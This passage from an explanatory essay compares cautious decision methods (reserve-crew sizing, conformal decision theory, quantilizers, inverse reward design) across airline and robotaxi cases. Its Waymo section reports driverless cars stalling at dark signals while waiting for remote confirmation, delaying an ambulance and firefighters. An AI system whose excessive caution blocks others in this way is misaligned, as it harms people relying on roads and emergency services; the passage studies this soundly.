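The first three reserve crews cost about $10,000 for each bad day they prevent, while going from five to eight costs about $66,000. A manager can compare these figures with the cost of cancelling flights, which is easier than choosing a weight for an impact measure.

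IndiGo is again the case where this would have helped most. In the earlier example, the night rules raised an airline's total need for captains by 5%. An airline with eight reserve crews per 100 could have absorbed that increase and still covered three absences. It would have been short on about two days in five, usually by only one or two crews. Those shortages would have been a nuisance for a few months while it trained more pilots, but they wouldn't have grounded a third of its flights.

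The table assumes that absences are independent, but a storm can cause many at once. A quarter of Southwest's crews were based at the two airports that the December 2022 storm hit hardest. Guarding against that many absences would take at least a quarter more crews every day, and Southwest had enough crews anyway. The method also protects only against variation in quantities that a planner has listed as uncertain, and nobody at Netherlands Railways would have listed boredom.

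### Adjusting caution after failures

Planners who don't know how cautious to be can start with a guess and correct it. *Conformal decision theory*, which Lekeufack and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a simple rule for this:

> λ tomorrow = λ today + η × (loss today − α)

Here λ is the level of caution, the loss runs from 0 for a good day to 1 for a bad one, α is the share of bad days the owner will accept, and η is the step size. Overman and Bayati combined this rule with AUP in 2026.

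Let λ be the number of reserve crews, α 2% and η 5. A bad day adds 4.9 crews and a good day removes 0.1, so it takes 49 good days to undo one bad one. Adding up all the steps gives

> share of bad days = α + (final λ − first λ) ÷ (η × number of days)

Suppose the airline starts with five reserve crews, and having ten or more always prevents a bad day. The number of reserve crews can never go above 14.9, because it rises only after a bad day and bad days happen only when it is below ten. The formula allows at most nine bad days over a year, and over many years the share of bad days falls to 2% or less. These limits hold for any weather, even if an opponent chooses it.

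An airline would find the rule hard to follow, though, because it can't hire five crews overnight. The rule also lowers caution whenever nothing goes wrong. After 50 good days the five reserve crews are gone, much as a real airline's buffer can disappear during a quiet period. And one bad day counts as 1 at most, so a collapse that strands 300,000 people has no more effect on the program than one that strands a few hundred. The rule suits small, frequent failures, such as missed connections, much better than events like IndiGo's.

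The guarantee also requires that enough caution eventually prevents harm. On the evening of 20 December 2025 in San Francisco, this wasn't true.

### The robotaxis that waited for an answer

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco that day and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo runs driverless taxis in the city, and they treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for a reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company set up these checks in its early days "out of an abundance of caution".

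In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 23:00. They had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 17:00 the cars' requests rose far above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 17:55.

According to the filing, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more and drove on by themselves after more than 96% of them. After the rest, people had to retrieve the cars. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Waymo at first treated the number as confidential, and Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company refused to share it at a hearing in January. Later accounts of "over 1,500" stalled robotaxis seem to have confused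 stops with cars, though one car can stop several times.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

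An example with invented numbers shows how a sensible check can do this. Suppose 400 cars each reach a dark signal every five minutes while moving, and 20 remote workers each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour between them. If cars ask at one signal in ten, they send fewer than 500 requests an hour, and about eight cars are waiting at any moment. If they ask at one signal in three, the workers can't keep up. Cars pile up until only 300 are still moving, because 300 cars send 1,200 requests an hour, which is all the workers can answer. The other 100 are waiting at junctions, each for about five minutes. Making the cars roughly three times as cautious therefore leaves about 12 times as many of them blocking the road.

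A single car that waits briefly to avoid a collision causes little disruption. But the rule for when a car should request help took no account of the other cars waiting for the same workers, so the blocked streets were a side effect of a safety measure. The Voice of San Francisco quotes Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, who attributed the trouble to the scale of the blackout and "our system's cautious approach". Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, blamed the company's management of its operations rather than the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025). Both explanations can be right, because the software generated the requests and managers decided how many workers would be available to answer them.

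Waymo can fairly reply that a wrong decision at a dark junction might have killed somebody. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, which suggests that they could have managed with fewer checks, although some of those crossings followed a check. The company has kept the checks, but it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there request them less often. An internal alert also reports any sudden rise in requests.

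KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported from a city hearing in March that Waymo had 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars nationwide, and that its representatives couldn't say how many staff it had added for emergencies. From July 2026, a state law required companies to answer emergency services within 30 seconds.

In the blackout, an agent that asks about anything uncertain would have done what Waymo's cars did. An agent using inverse reward design, with its current position as the reference, would have stopped without asking. Conformal tuning would have failed too. If it had counted each blocked junction as a loss, it would have made the cars more cautious, and they would have blocked more junctions.

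A quantilizer based on human drivers might have done best, because people rarely sit still for five minutes at a dark traffic signal. Robust optimisation could have worked out how many workers to have ready if, say, 300 cars sent requests at once, but somebody would first have had to realise that this could happen.

### Stopping the service in advance

During the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, Waymo's cars contributed to gridlock in San Francisco. Mayor Daniel Lurie later wrote to the state that, according to reports, the manual controls for emergency services had not worked as designed. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) says he asked for working controls and for proof that driverless cars can handle large incidents. Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, reported proposed federal standards meant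 to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

California nonetheless approved a larger service area in August that included Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*, 2026). On 17 November the state ordered Waymo off its freeways after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Six days later the company paused its San Francisco service ahead of heavy rain and unusually high tides, and the mayor announced the pause (St. Clair, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*, 2026).

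Pausing the fleet in advance avoids the worst of December's problem, because the cars are in a depot rather than at a junction. It works only when somebody sees the trouble coming, as with a storm, and it leaves riders without a service. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told ABC7 San Francisco that such restrictions could be a short-term solution but not a permanent one, since a hospital technician still has to get to work. Losing the service matters much less while the city has other taxis and buses. If robotaxis replace most of them, switching the fleet off will itself strand people.

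### Verdicts on the cases

The table assumes that each company had used whichever of these methods suited it best, with the data it had at the time.

| Case | What caution would have avoided | Cost | What would still have failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American, 2017 and 2022 | Most of the wrongly approved drops | Some pilots wait for an answer | The faulty data or check |
| Southwest | Little | More questions for busy schedulers | The crew records |
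| IndiGo | Much of the collapse | A few per cent more crews | Managers could choose to guard against nothing |
| United | Probably the forced removal | Higher offers, or a disrupted flight from Louisville | The shortage of seats |
| Netherlands Railways | Probably the strikes | Slow consultation and smaller gains in punctuality | Delays passing from train to train |
| Flexi-fare | Many of the empty berths | Much of the extra revenue | Fares would still ignore airlines |
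| Spiral-down | Little | Slower response to real changes in demand | The forecast |
| Uber, Sydney siege | The fourfold fares | Fewer cars, and false alarms at unusual events | Some people would find no car |
| Uber's drivers | Almost nothing | Lower fares in real shortages | Drivers could still go offline together |
| Waymo | Nothing, if the cars asked or stopped | Blocked streets | Too few people to answer |

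American's 2017 failure shows a clear advantage of conservative agents over impact measures, which would have missed it. Without relying on the false staffing figures, a cautious program could have noticed that pilots were dropping far more trips than usual. If pilots normally drop 200 trips in a night and the program stops for a human check at 400, no more than 400 are dropped before the check, even if the staffing figures are wrong. The airline would need someone on duty overnight to do the check.

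An agent that judges safety by what is familiar can miss harm that is routine or gradual. When drivers go offline at an airport every evening, shortages there look normal. In the spiral-down example, the airline's protection level falls a little with each flight, so a program that learns what is normal from recent flights will come to accept the lower levels.

At United, a cautious rule would have left passengers in their seats unless they agreed to leave. United later promised to collect bids before boarding, which is a form of querying. Neither would have produced four more seats, so the crew might have missed its flight to Newark.

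Southwest shows the same danger as Waymo, since a cautious program would have put its questions to the airline's schedulers. In the earlier example, the schedulers kept up with 60 new changes an hour as long as fewer than 40% of repairs failed. If answering the program's questions had taken a tenth of their time, the backlog would have started to grow once a third of repairs failed.
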